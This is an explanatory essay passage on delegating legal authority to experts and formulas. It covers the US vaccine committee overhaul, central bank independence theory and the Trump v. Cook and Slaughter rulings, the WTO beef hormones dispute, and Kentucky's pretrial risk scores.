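Insurers therefore still had to cover the HIV drugs, but only because the Court found that the experts were under a politician's control. Less than two weeks later, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called off the task force's July meeting, and the task force didn't meet again that year. Its existing recommendations remained in force, but it couldn't add to or update them without meeting.

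### A new vaccine panel with the old panel's powers

Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, had already used his power over the other panel, the vaccine committee. On 9 June 2025, eighteen days before the *Braidwood* ruling, he dismissed all 17 members, and two days later he named eight replacements. No law required him to show misconduct by the members he dismissed. He argued that they had too many conflicts of interest and that only replacing them all would restore public trust. Medical organisations replied that the old members had disclosed their interests, and that several of the replacements were known for opposing vaccines or exaggerating their risks.

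The 2010 law names the committee but doesn't say what kind of experts must sit on it, so Kennedy gained the power Congress had given to a panel of experts by appointing new members. Insurers had to pay for what those members recommended once the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which Kennedy oversees, adopted their votes. Another law, from 1993, lets the committee decide which vaccines the government provides free to about half of American children.

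Replacing the members of the EPA's clean air committee had a weaker effect than replacing the vaccine committee's. The EPA has to respond to the clean air committee's advice, and a judge who doubts the new members can look at the studies behind that advice. An insurer has to pay for a vaccine that the vaccine committee recommends, whether the committee's reasons are good or bad, and has no duty to pay once the committee stops recommending it. The strong legal force of these recommendations made the vaccine committee more useful to a secretary who wanted to change policy.

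In September 2025 the new committee stopped recommending a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox for children under four. Once the CDC adopted the vote, the law no longer required insurers to cover it at that age, though they still had to cover separate injections against the same diseases. In December the committee stopped advising that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine, and left the decision to parents and doctors when the mother had tested negative. That changed much less for insurers, because federal officials treat a vaccine as recommended even if the committee leaves the choice to families.

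In January 2026 the CDC went further and, without a committee vote, cut the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child from 17 to 11. It said that insurers would still have to cover the other vaccines, so the new committee's power over payment had caused little direct harm to coverage by then. The changes to the advice itself may matter more, since parents who hear that a vaccine is optional may not ask for it even if it is free.

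### What courts, states and insurers did

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, suspended the appointments of most of the committee's new members, the votes they had taken and the January changes to the childhood vaccine schedule. He found that Kennedy had probably broken the law on federal advisory committees, which requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced". The ruling limits whom a secretary may choose, but it didn't reinstate the old members or stop Kennedy from choosing new ones.

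In September 2025 the insurers' main trade group, AHIP, had already promised that its members would keep covering every vaccine the committee had recommended as of 1 September, at no charge to patients, until the end of 2026. Most vaccines cost far less than treating the diseases they prevent, so the promise was probably not expensive. But it was voluntary, so patients who rely on it have less protection than they had under the law.

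More than twenty states have changed their rules to depend less on the federal committee. Massachusetts required insurers to cover the vaccines that its own health department recommends. California adopted the federal recommendations as they stood on 1 January 2025 and let its health department modify them. Federal law prevents states from applying such rules to employers who pay their workers' medical bills directly instead of buying insurance. These employers cover more than 60% of the workers who get health insurance through their jobs.

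A later secretary can't change a list fixed on a certain date, but such a list also can't include vaccines developed after that date. California therefore gave the job of updating its list to a department whose director the governor appoints. A future governor who distrusts vaccines could use that department much as Kennedy used the federal committee.

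## Independent central banks and protection from dismissal

Central bankers in most rich countries have the legal protection from dismissal that the American vaccine committee lacked. The law also lets them set the country's short-term interest rate rather than just advise on it.

### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

Congress requires the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, by law to pursue "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". A committee of its seven governors and five heads of its regional banks sets interest rates. Governors serve 14-year terms that end at different times, so a president who serves eight years can normally fill only four of the seven seats unless governors leave early. The president may dismiss a governor only "for cause". The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) adds that the Federal Reserve sets its own budget, so Congress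 can't punish it by cutting its funds.

In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished a central bank's freedom to choose its goal from its freedom to choose the means. The Bank of England is free to choose only the means. The chancellor gives it an inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank sets the interest rate it thinks will meet the target. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can take over the decision, but its order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it.

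The European Central Bank has more freedom. The EU's treaties require it to keep prices stable but give no figure, so it chose its own inflation target of 2%. Its mandate can change only if every member state agrees. The Federal Reserve also chose its own 2% target, in 2012, and decides how much unemployment to risk to reach it.

### Why a government's promise of low inflation fails

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, and Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, worked out why a government that dislikes inflation may still produce it. Suppose it wants output, the amount the economy produces, to be *k* per cent above normal. Workers and firms fix wages and prices in advance, so each point of inflation they didn't expect raises output by *b* per cent. If inflation is *π* and people expected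 *e*, the government's loss is

*π*² + *w*(*b*(*π* − *e*) − *k*)²,

where *w* is the weight it puts on output. Let *w* be 0.5, *b* be 1 and *k* be 4.

If people expect no inflation and the government delivers none, output stays normal and the loss is 0.5 × 4² = 8. But the government can cut its loss to 5.3 by letting inflation rise to 1.33%. People who understand this will expect 1.33%, and the government's best choice then rises to 1.78%. Expectations catch up with policy only at

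*π* = *w* × *b* × *k* = 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2.

At 2% inflation the government no longer gains from further surprises. Output is back to normal because nobody was surprised, and the loss is 2² + 8 = 12. The government would have been better off if zero inflation had been its only option. Kydland and Prescott favoured fixed rules for this reason, and some members of Congress have since proposed tying the Federal Reserve to a formula.

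Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested handing the decision to a banker who cares less about output than the government does. If the banker's weight on output is *v*, average inflation falls to *v* × *b* × *k*. The drawback appears when an unexpected shock hits the economy after people have set their wages. Suppose that, if the bank did nothing, such a shock would cut output by 3% in half of all years and raise it by 3% in the other half.

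| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Inflation in a bad year | Output in a bad year | Government's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as government) | 2.0% | 3.0% | −2.0% | 15.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 1.3% | −2.5% | 12.0 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | −3.0% | 12.5 |

The government does better with a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does, even though recessions are deeper under such a banker. A banker who cares only about inflation goes too far, because he does nothing to soften recessions.

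The model also shows why the banker needs protection from dismissal. In a bad year, the banker in the middle row allows 1.3% inflation, but the government would by then prefer 2.6%. If it can dismiss him, people will expect it to, and the benefit disappears. Bennett McCallum made this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995), arguing that delegation only moves the problem, since a government that can't keep a promise about inflation may not keep a promise to leave the bank alone either. Legal protection helps to the extent that the government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) showed that the government should keep the power to override the banker at a fixed cost, so that it would do so only in extreme conditions. The British Treasury's emergency power works roughly like this.

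Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, thought the model misdescribed central bankers. In *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998), he reported that he and his colleagues didn't try to push output above normal. In the model, that sets *k* to zero, which removes the extra inflation without making recessions deeper. On his account, a country needs bankers with a realistic aim more than bankers who care little about jobs. They would still need protection from politicians whose aims are less realistic.

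### Whether independence lowers inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, or with how much they varied, so the study did not find the deeper recessions that Rogoff's model predicts.

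Central bank independence may not be the cause of low inflation, because countries that hate inflation may both keep it low and create independent central banks. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and would probably have punished a government that let prices soar even without an independent central bank. Adam Posen (1993), in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation*, argued that banks and other financial firms lobby for low inflation, and that independence lasts only where those firms are strong enough to defend it.

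A sudden reform gives better evidence, because a country's attitude to inflation rarely changes in a day. In May 1997 Britain's new Labour government unexpectedly announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. In *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, Mark Spiegel (1998) compared the prices of ordinary government bonds and bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and estimated that investors lowered their forecast of long-run inflation by roughly half a percentage point. This supports the theory's claim about expectations, though it is a single case and doesn't show what inflation would have been without the reform.

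Studies of many reforms suggest that the effect of legal independence depends on whether politicians obey the law. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) covered 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. In developing countries, a central bank's legal independence did not predict inflation, but how often its governors lost their jobs did. However, Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) found in *More Effective Than We Thought* that greater legal independence went with lower inflation in 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues (2008) found in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* that reform had the largest effects where institutions put moderate limits on politicians. They reasoned that politicians under weak limits ignore the new law, while those under strong limits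 were already running sensible policies.

Political pressure can also work without a change in the law. Before the 1972 election, President Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve's chair, for lower interest rates. For *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel counted meetings and calls between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, and used the Nixon episode to separate pressure from ordinary contact. He estimated that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's would raise prices by about 8% in the long run, with no gain in output. The result is close to the model's prediction, but its size depends heavily on the evidence from Nixon's presidency.

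Turkey shows how dismissing central bankers can lead to high inflation. President Erdoğan removed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the last of them two days after the bank raised interest rates to 19%. The next governor cut rates to 14% by the end of 2021 while inflation was rising, and inflation reached 85% in October 2022. Energy prices pushed up inflation in other countries too that year, but it peaked at about 11% in the euro area and Britain. That was still more than five times their central banks' targets, so independence doesn't protect a country from its central bank's forecasting mistakes.

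### Paul Tucker's conditions

Low inflation doesn't by itself answer Estlund's question about what makes the expert the boss. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tries to answer it in *Unelected Power* (2018). He thinks a democracy should hand a decision to an independent agency only under certain conditions, including these:

- Legislators can state a clear goal and monitor whether the agency meets it.
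- The public's preferences about that goal are fairly stable.
- Politicians would struggle to stick to the goal themselves.
- The agency's tools should work, and enough outside experts exist to judge how it uses them.
- The agency won't have to make large choices about who gains and loses, or about society's values.

Expertise alone isn't enough for Tucker. He also wants a commitment problem like the one in Kydland and Prescott's model.

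Setting interest rates to meet a 2% target satisfies these conditions well. The Federal Reserve satisfies the first less well, because Congress gave it goals that can conflict and set no numerical target for any of them. When inflation reached 9% in 2022, unelected officials had to decide how many jobs to put at risk to bring it down.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A higher interest rate hurts people with mortgages and helps people with savings. Tucker can accept this as a side effect of pursuing a goal that legislators chose, particularly as rates later fall again. The bonds that central banks bought after the 2008 financial crisis, when interest rates were already near zero, are harder to justify this way. The purchases raised the price of financial assets, and the Bank of England reported in 2012 that the richest 5% of British households held 40% of those assets outside pensions.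 The Bank replied to critics that most people would have been worse off without the purchases because the recession would have been deeper. That may be true, but the Federal Reserve also bought mortgage bonds, which favoured home buyers over other borrowers. Tucker wants legislators to settle in advance which assets a central bank may buy and whom it may rescue.

### The end of protection for most US agencies

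A delegation that meets all of Tucker's conditions may still violate the US Constitution. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He accused them of none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

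In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld the same statute against President Roosevelt, and Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection from dismissal. The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president so that voters know whom to blame. Officials who use that power act as the president's deputies, and he can't answer for people he can't remove. The 1935 decision had avoided this conclusion by describing the Federal Trade Commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that any agency that carries out Congress's commands against private parties uses executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The commission does this when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies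 and takes them to court. Roberts also argued that protecting an agency from the president doesn't take politics out of it, because the agency then tends to depend more on Congress.

Justice Sotomayor answered for the three dissenters that the Constitution doesn't mention a power to dismiss officials, and that more than a dozen presidents had lived with independent agencies. She pointed out that other safeguards stop working once officials lose their protection from dismissal. Congress can require seats for both parties, for example, but without that protection a president can dismiss everyone from the other party, as Trump did at the commission.

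### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, a different majority ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. In August 2025 a federal housing official had accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents from 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve. Trump demanded her resignation on social media within half an hour and announced her dismissal five days later. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before. Cook called the accusation a pretext for punishing her over interest rates, in a statement quoted in Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*.

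Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, gave "for cause" some substance:

- Judges can review whether the president has a valid cause.
- The cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job.
- The president must first explain the evidence and give the governor a chance to respond by a stated deadline.

The government hadn't disputed that Congress may protect the governors, but Justice Thomas did, and Roberts responded by citing history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. It then limited its own power by creating a bank outside its control, an early answer to the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which opened in 1791 and 1817, were also largely free of the president's control. The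 president chose only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition of keeping politics out of monetary policy.

Justices on both sides of *Slaughter* thought the two rulings conflicted. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, asked how history could support "both a categorical rule and a carveout". Sotomayor, who was in the majority in *Cook*, asked why the founders' fear of political interference should protect only agencies that influence monetary policy. Thomas argued that the early banks were poor precedents because they could not regulate other banks and did not officially set monetary policy. Only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined both majority opinions in full.

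The criticism is persuasive, because the Federal Reserve writes rules for banks and can seek fines of up to $1 million a day, which makes its power executive by the test in *Slaughter*. Roberts answered that a central bank may grow along with the economy it manages, but this doesn't explain why other agencies may not. Kavanaugh argued more practically that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's independence could cause turmoil in the world economy. The exception may still be safer than the five-to-four vote suggests, because only Thomas wanted to declare the protection unconstitutional. The other three dissenters objected mainly that the majority had decided too much too early in the case.

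The ruling didn't decide whether Trump has a valid cause to dismiss Cook, and he has tried again to dismiss her. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported in October that the committee would question her at a White House hearing. By mid-November the hearing had been postponed to December, and Cook had refused to attend, calling the process unfair and its outcome predetermined, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). If Trump dismisses her after the hearing, judges will have to decide how much protection the "for cause" requirement gives.

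### What Congress can still build

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of commissions at will, including those that regulate nuclear power and dangerous consumer products. The Supreme Court left open whether lower-ranking officials and civil servants, such as the scientists who work for these agencies, can keep their protection from dismissal.

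A new expert body that writes binding rules would probably need a head whom the president can dismiss at will. The law that created the Medicare board allowed the president to remove its members only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, and that clause probably would not survive today. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests the justices may look for evidence that the founders made a similar body independent. Congress could try to provide that evidence, but the founders left few precedents for regulating drugs or power grids.

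Congress also cannot count on being able to give the Federal Reserve new tasks. In a footnote, Roberts declined to suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. The law firm Jones Day's *SCOTUS* treats this as a prohibition, though Roberts only withheld approval.

Bodies that only help Congress do its own work have a stronger legal claim to independence, because Roberts wrote that Congress may grant it. The Congressional Budget Office seems to be one, since it regulates nobody. Congress can still give a list drawn up by experts default force if the president has to approve the list first, as he did with base closures.

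For agencies that do regulate, Congress could require a minimum number of members before the agency can act, or more than a simple majority for its decisions. The second rule would prevent the president's party from acting alone on a commission with members from both parties. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may make agencies slow or unable to act at all. A president may also exploit them. Trump's dismissal of a member of the federal labour board in January 2025 left the board without enough members to decide cases for most of the year.

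Congress could instead take back powers that it gave to agencies when it expected them to be independent. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, questioned whether Congress would have given agencies so much authority if it had foreseen the ruling. But a president is likely to veto a bill that takes power from officials he now controls, so Congress would need the votes to override him.

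## Trade rules that require scientific grounds, and the beef hormones dispute

No country can rewrite a treaty alone, whereas Congress can repeal a statute that binds it to expert advice. One World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty lets members restrict imports of food, animals and plants on health grounds only if science supports the restriction. The European Union has banned beef from hormone-treated cattle since 1989, even though it lost a case over the ban in 1998.

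### How the treaty makes science a condition

Governments that want to protect their farmers from competition can disguise the protection as a health rule. WTO staff, in a guide reprinted by Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, call such a rule "a particularly deceptive and difficult barrier to challenge". The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, known as the SPS Agreement, took effect in 1995 to deal with this problem. Its main rules are these:

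- *Evidence (Article 2.2).* A country may not keep a health restriction without sufficient scientific evidence.
- *International standards (Article 3).* A restriction that conforms to an international standard is presumed lawful. The standards for food come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a body of governments under two United Nations agencies.
- *Stricter rules (Articles 3.3 and 5.1).* A country may choose more protection than the standard gives, but it must base its rule on an assessment of the risk.
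- *Provisional rules (Article 5.7).* If the evidence is insufficient, a country may restrict imports on the information it has. It must then seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

Suppose Codex allows two micrograms of a drug per kilogram of beef. A country with the same limit is fairly safe from challenge. A country that allows none can also win a challenge, but only if it has assessed what harm the residue might do, so the standard has a kind of default force.

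A panel, usually of three trade officials or lawyers, hears any dispute. Until 2019 the loser could appeal on points of law to the seven-member Appellate Body. The ruling then took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The WTO can't repeal a country's law, but if the loser keeps its rule, the winner may get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods.

### The European ban and the Codex vote

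Many American ranchers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster on less feed. European consumers turned against the practice in the 1970s, after reports that French farmers had illegally given calves a synthetic hormone and that Italian adolescents had hormonal disorders. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* describes how Europe began restricting the hormones in 1981 and fully applied a ban on imports of hormone-treated meat in 1989. The ban covers three natural and three synthetic hormones, and European farmers may not use them to promote growth either. The United States responded with 100% tariffs on $93 million of European goods a year.

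The SPS Agreement made Codex standards much more important because they now helped to decide which food rules were safe from legal challenge. They still did not bind members, as a British minister told Parliament in October 1995 (Hansard 1995). In July of that year, Codex considered residue limits for five of the six hormones. A separate committee of scientists (JECFA) assesses such drugs for Codex, but governments vote on the limits. European countries wanted to wait for a scientific conference later in the year, but lost a vote on adjourning by 31 to 28. The Codex Alimentarius Commission then adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions, in a secret ballot that the United States had requested.

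The conference found no evidence that using natural hormones to promote growth posed a health risk. European farm ministers still kept the ban and tightened its enforcement. The Independent reported that only Britain objected.

Codex also changed once its standards gained new legal force. Burkard (2017), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, describes the early Codex as a club of senior officials who sought consensus, and finds that it increasingly resorted to majority votes after 1995. In 2012 Codex adopted limits for ractopamine, another growth drug, by 69 votes to 67, according to the US agriculture department (USDA, 2012). The European Commission's observer had condemned the secret ballot in 1995, but in 2012 the EU asked for one. When votes are this close, the trading interests of a few governments can decide what counts as the international standard.

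### The 1998 ruling and the price of ignoring it

The United States and Canada challenged the ban, and a panel ruled against Europe in August 1997. It read the treaty as requiring countries to match Codex standards unless they could justify something stricter. The environmental law group Earthjustice protested in *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization* that this turned a contested, non-binding standard into an obligation. In January 1998 the Appellate Body rejected the panel's reading. It held that a country must base its rules on the standards but has room to differ from them, and that a complaining country must first make a case against the stricter rule.

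Europe still lost because it had no adequate risk assessment. Its studies examined whether hormones in general could cause cancer, not whether residues in meat from treated cattle could. George Lucier, one of the scientists who advised the panel, estimated that such meat would give about one woman in a million breast cancer. The Appellate Body gave his estimate little weight because he had not studied those residues himself.

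*United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), a later WTO ruling in the dispute, explains that a country may act on a risk of any size and may rely on a minority of respected scientists, so the small size of the risk was not why Europe lost. But the country must identify a real possibility of harm, and it is not enough that science can never prove anything completely safe.

Europe had until May 1999 to comply. It commissioned 17 studies and kept the ban. The United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year, and WTO arbitrators allowed $116.8 million. Canada was allowed C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. In July 1999 the United States put 100% tariffs on Roquefort cheese, truffles, Dijon mustard and other goods. It spared Britain, which supported lifting the ban. American imports of the listed products fell from about $130 million in the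 late 1990s to under $15 million in 2008, so Europe's exporters lost roughly the amount the arbitrators had set.

This resembles Lohmann's proposal that a government should be able to override its central bank if it accepts a fixed penalty. But most of the people penalized in this case were not the ones who had wanted the ban. Cheesemakers lost sales while European beef farmers kept their protection, and the tariffs did nothing to help American ranchers sell beef.

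### How panels choose their scientists

In 2003 Europe changed the legal basis of the ban. It permanently banned one hormone, estradiol, after its assessment found it to be carcinogenic, and provisionally banned the other five while it looked for more evidence. Europe argued that it now complied with the treaty, so the tariffs should end. The United States and Canada disagreed, and a new panel had to examine the science.

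Article 11.2 tells panels to seek advice from experts and to consult both sides about whom to choose. The WTO's 2008 ruling describes how this panel did it:

1. It collected 71 names from international organisations and the governments in the dispute. Forty people were available, and 35 supplied their CVs and details of possible conflicts of interest.
2. The governments could object to any candidate. At least one of them objected to everyone except one person.
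3. The panel picked six, leaving out people with close links to drug companies, hormone policy or campaign groups.
4. The experts answered written questions individually, then took questions from the panel and the governments at a meeting.

Two of the six, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had helped write JECFA's assessments of the hormones. Europe's new assessment criticised that work, so Europe objected that they would be judging a challenge to their own conclusions. The panel answered that scientists are used to revising their views, and that it needed people who understood JECFA's reasoning. It had also found only six available candidates with extensive expertise in risk analysis, and at least one government had objected to each of them.

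In October 2008 the Appellate Body agreed with Europe that choosing the two men had compromised the panel's impartiality. This is a sensible rule for a fair hearing, but in a small field it can exclude the scientists who know most about a standard, because they are often the ones who wrote it.

### How far judges may second-guess a government

The Appellate Body also found that the panel had applied the wrong test. A panel should decide whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support a government's risk assessment, not whether the assessment is correct. American courts review an agency's reasons in a similar way. The panel has to identify the science the government relied on, confirm that it comes from a qualified source, and check that the conclusions follow from it and are enough to justify the restriction. This panel had instead surveyed its six experts and sided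 with the majority, or with whichever answer was most specific and best supported.

One main disagreement was whether estradiol damages genes. Europe argued that it does, and that no dose could therefore be called safe. Boobis saw no good evidence of such damage in living bodies. Another expert, Vincent Cogliano, thought that Europe and the North American governments were each relying on an unproven assumption. The Appellate Body said the panel should have considered whether his answer showed some scientific support for Europe's position, even if most experts rejected that position.

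The Appellate Body overturned the panel's findings against the ban but did not decide whether the ban was lawful. It told the governments to settle that question in new proceedings, so the Congressional Research Service goes too far in describing the ruling as finding the ban compatible with WTO law. Meanwhile, both the ban and the tariffs stayed in place, and all three governments declared victory, according to *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, a note from the American Society of International Law.

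A later case gave governments more freedom to define their goals. In 2013 South Korea banned all fish from eight Japanese prefectures because of leaks from the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant. Japan proposed that Korea test the fish for radioactive caesium instead. In 2018 a panel agreed that testing would keep consumers' exposure below Korea's limit of one millisievert a year, and so found the ban stricter than necessary. The Appellate Body reversed this finding in April 2019 because the panel had in effect judged the ban against the numerical limit alone, although Korea also aimed to keep radioactivity in food as low as reasonably achievable. Korea kept the ban. When a government's goal is partly qualitative, its rule is harder to challenge successfully, because an exporter can't prove with a measurement that a milder rule would meet the goal.

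### Protectionism or a public's choice

Supporters of the science requirement think it exposes protectionism, and a dispute over apples fits their view well. Japan required American orchards that exported apples to have 500-metre buffer zones and three inspections a year, to keep out a plant disease called fire blight. Nobody had shown that ripe, healthy apples spread the disease. Japan lost the case in 2003 and again in 2005, and then relaxed its rules.

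The hormones case fits less well. Many European farmers supported the ban because they feared cheap imports, and Europe had costly surpluses of beef, but the ban also applied to those farmers. The first panel found that the ban was partly a disguised restriction on trade. The Appellate Body reversed that finding in 1998, citing the depth of public anxiety about hormones, but still ruled against the ban. The requirement for scientific grounds can therefore rule out measures based on sincere fear as well as disguised protectionism.

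The treaty lets each country choose its own level of protection, even zero risk, as long as it shows that there is a risk. The 2008 and 2019 rulings made that easier to show. Critics who conclude that trade judges are overruling the public's choice of acceptable risk are therefore only partly right. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* argues, against some other scholars, that the Appellate Body has taken a "rather sensitive approach" in such disputes.

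The critics have a stronger case when the motives for a rule have nothing to do with measurable harm. European politicians also defended the ban on grounds of animal welfare and meat quality, which a risk assessment does not consider. In Estlund's terms, voters who don't want hormones in farming have a reason that the experts' knowledge does not answer. The treaty gives that reason no weight in judging a food safety rule, although Europe could still keep the ban by accepting the tariffs.

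### From tariffs to beef quotas

In May 2009 the two sides agreed that Europe would admit more hormone-free beef duty-free and the United States would gradually drop its tariffs. The United States removed the last of them in 2011. But the duty-free quota was open to other exporters, and Australia, Uruguay and Argentina filled most of it. In December 2016 American officials took steps to bring the tariffs back. A second deal, in 2019, reserved part of the quota for American beef.

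| Period | What Europe gave up to keep the ban |
|---|---|
| 1989–1996 | US tariffs of 100% on $93 million of exports a year |
| 1999–2011 | US tariffs of 100%, initially on $116.8 million of exports a year |
| 2009–2012 | Duty-free quota of 20,000 tonnes of hormone-free beef |
| From 2012 | Quota raised to 45,000 tonnes |
| After the 2019 deal | US share of the quota set at 18,500 tonnes, rising to 35,000 over seven years |

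According to Flammini, in *U.S. announces expanded beef trade with Europe*, the American share would be worth about $420 million a year at full size, up from about $150 million in sales before the deal. Europe kept the whole ban, and the cost shifted from its cheesemakers to its beef farmers, who now face more competition. American ranchers gained a market, but only for beef from cattle raised without hormones.

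### What force remains

Because the US blocked appointments, the Appellate Body lost the ability to hear appeals in December 2019, and its last member left in November 2020. Before then, a ruling could be stopped only if every WTO member agreed. But a panel's ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can now block it alone by appealing to a body with no members.

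Some governments still accept defeat, as Costa Rica did in 2022 when a panel ruled against its restrictions on Mexican avocados. But in January 2025 Panama appealed a ruling against its restrictions on Costa Rican food, which left the ruling without effect. The EU, Canada, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. The United States has not joined them, so either side could block the result of a new hormones case between the United States and the EU.

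The argument over hormones has moved to general trade talks. *Is the U.S. Pulling Back on Its Hormone-Treated Beef Demands?* (2025), on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, notes that the United States has traditionally held that bans on hormone-treated beef are unscientific and break trade rules. When the United States and Britain announced a deal in May 2025, the US agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, wanted Britain to take "all meats", but seemed to soften her position within days. Clayton (2025) reported in *Behind the US-UK Trade Deal, Hormone-Treated Beef Likely Remains a Complication* that British officials said hormone-treated beef would stay out. Britain had been the only EU country to oppose the ban in 1996, but it kept the ban after leaving the EU.

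The EU also held its position. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it agreed to simplify sanitary certificates, but the European Commission called its food safety standards a "clear red line", according to Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S* (2025). In May 2026 EU negotiators were still arguing over how to put the wider deal into effect, and President Trump was threatening a 25% tariff on European cars if they did not finish, according to Bloomberg's *EU Fails to Finalize US Trade Deal, Risking New Tariffs on Cars* (2026). The threat concerned the delay, not beef. No arbitrator set a limit on the threatened tariff, whereas WTO arbitrators had cut the American claim over hormones by more than 40% in 1999.

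## What happened when a computed result became the legal default

In the hormones dispute, scientists studied the risk and governments argued over the findings. Some laws instead give legal force to a number that a formula or computer program calculates for each case, without an expert reviewing the case.

### Four degrees of reliance

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge may require *money bail*, a sum that the defendant must hand over to leave jail and gets back after turning up in court and staying out of trouble. The economist Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, distinguishes four ways of making such decisions:

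1. *No algorithm.* The judge has only the facts of the case.
2. *A prediction.* The judge also learns how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again.
3. *A prediction with a recommendation.* The judge also learns what the law or the algorithm's designers would have her do about it.
4. *A rule that decides.* The algorithm's result settles the matter, and no judge is involved.

Kentucky has tried all four. It has scored defendants since 1976. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) reprints the checklist the state adopted in March 2011. The answers to twelve questions added up to a score between 0 and 24. Another pending case added 7 points, an earlier conviction for escape 3, and most other risk factors 1 or 2. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. A court officer phoned a judge within a day of the arrest and could mention the risk level, and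 the judge decided within minutes.

In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the risk level and made release without money bail the presumption for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could override the presumption by giving a reason, and according to Albright a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The statute's wording still sounds close to binding for low-risk defendants, whose release the court "shall order" in FindLaw's text.

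The checklist's risk score came from statistics, but the legislature made a political choice about where the presumption should start. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. A cut-off of about 4 points would have matched what judges already did. The legislature chose 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail.

### Why the Kentucky studies seem to disagree

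Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the law had achieved little. If judges had always followed the presumption, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants, while some judges granted it to more than 70% and others to almost none.

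Albright found that the recommendation had a large effect. Defendants with a score of 13 are much like those with a score of 14, but only those with 13 got a recommendation of release without money bail. After the law took effect, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release them on those terms than defendants with 14. The gap had been 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges treated a "moderate" label more leniently than a "high" one and because more of the defendants with 14 had felony convictions. The recommendation therefore added about 6.2 percentage points.

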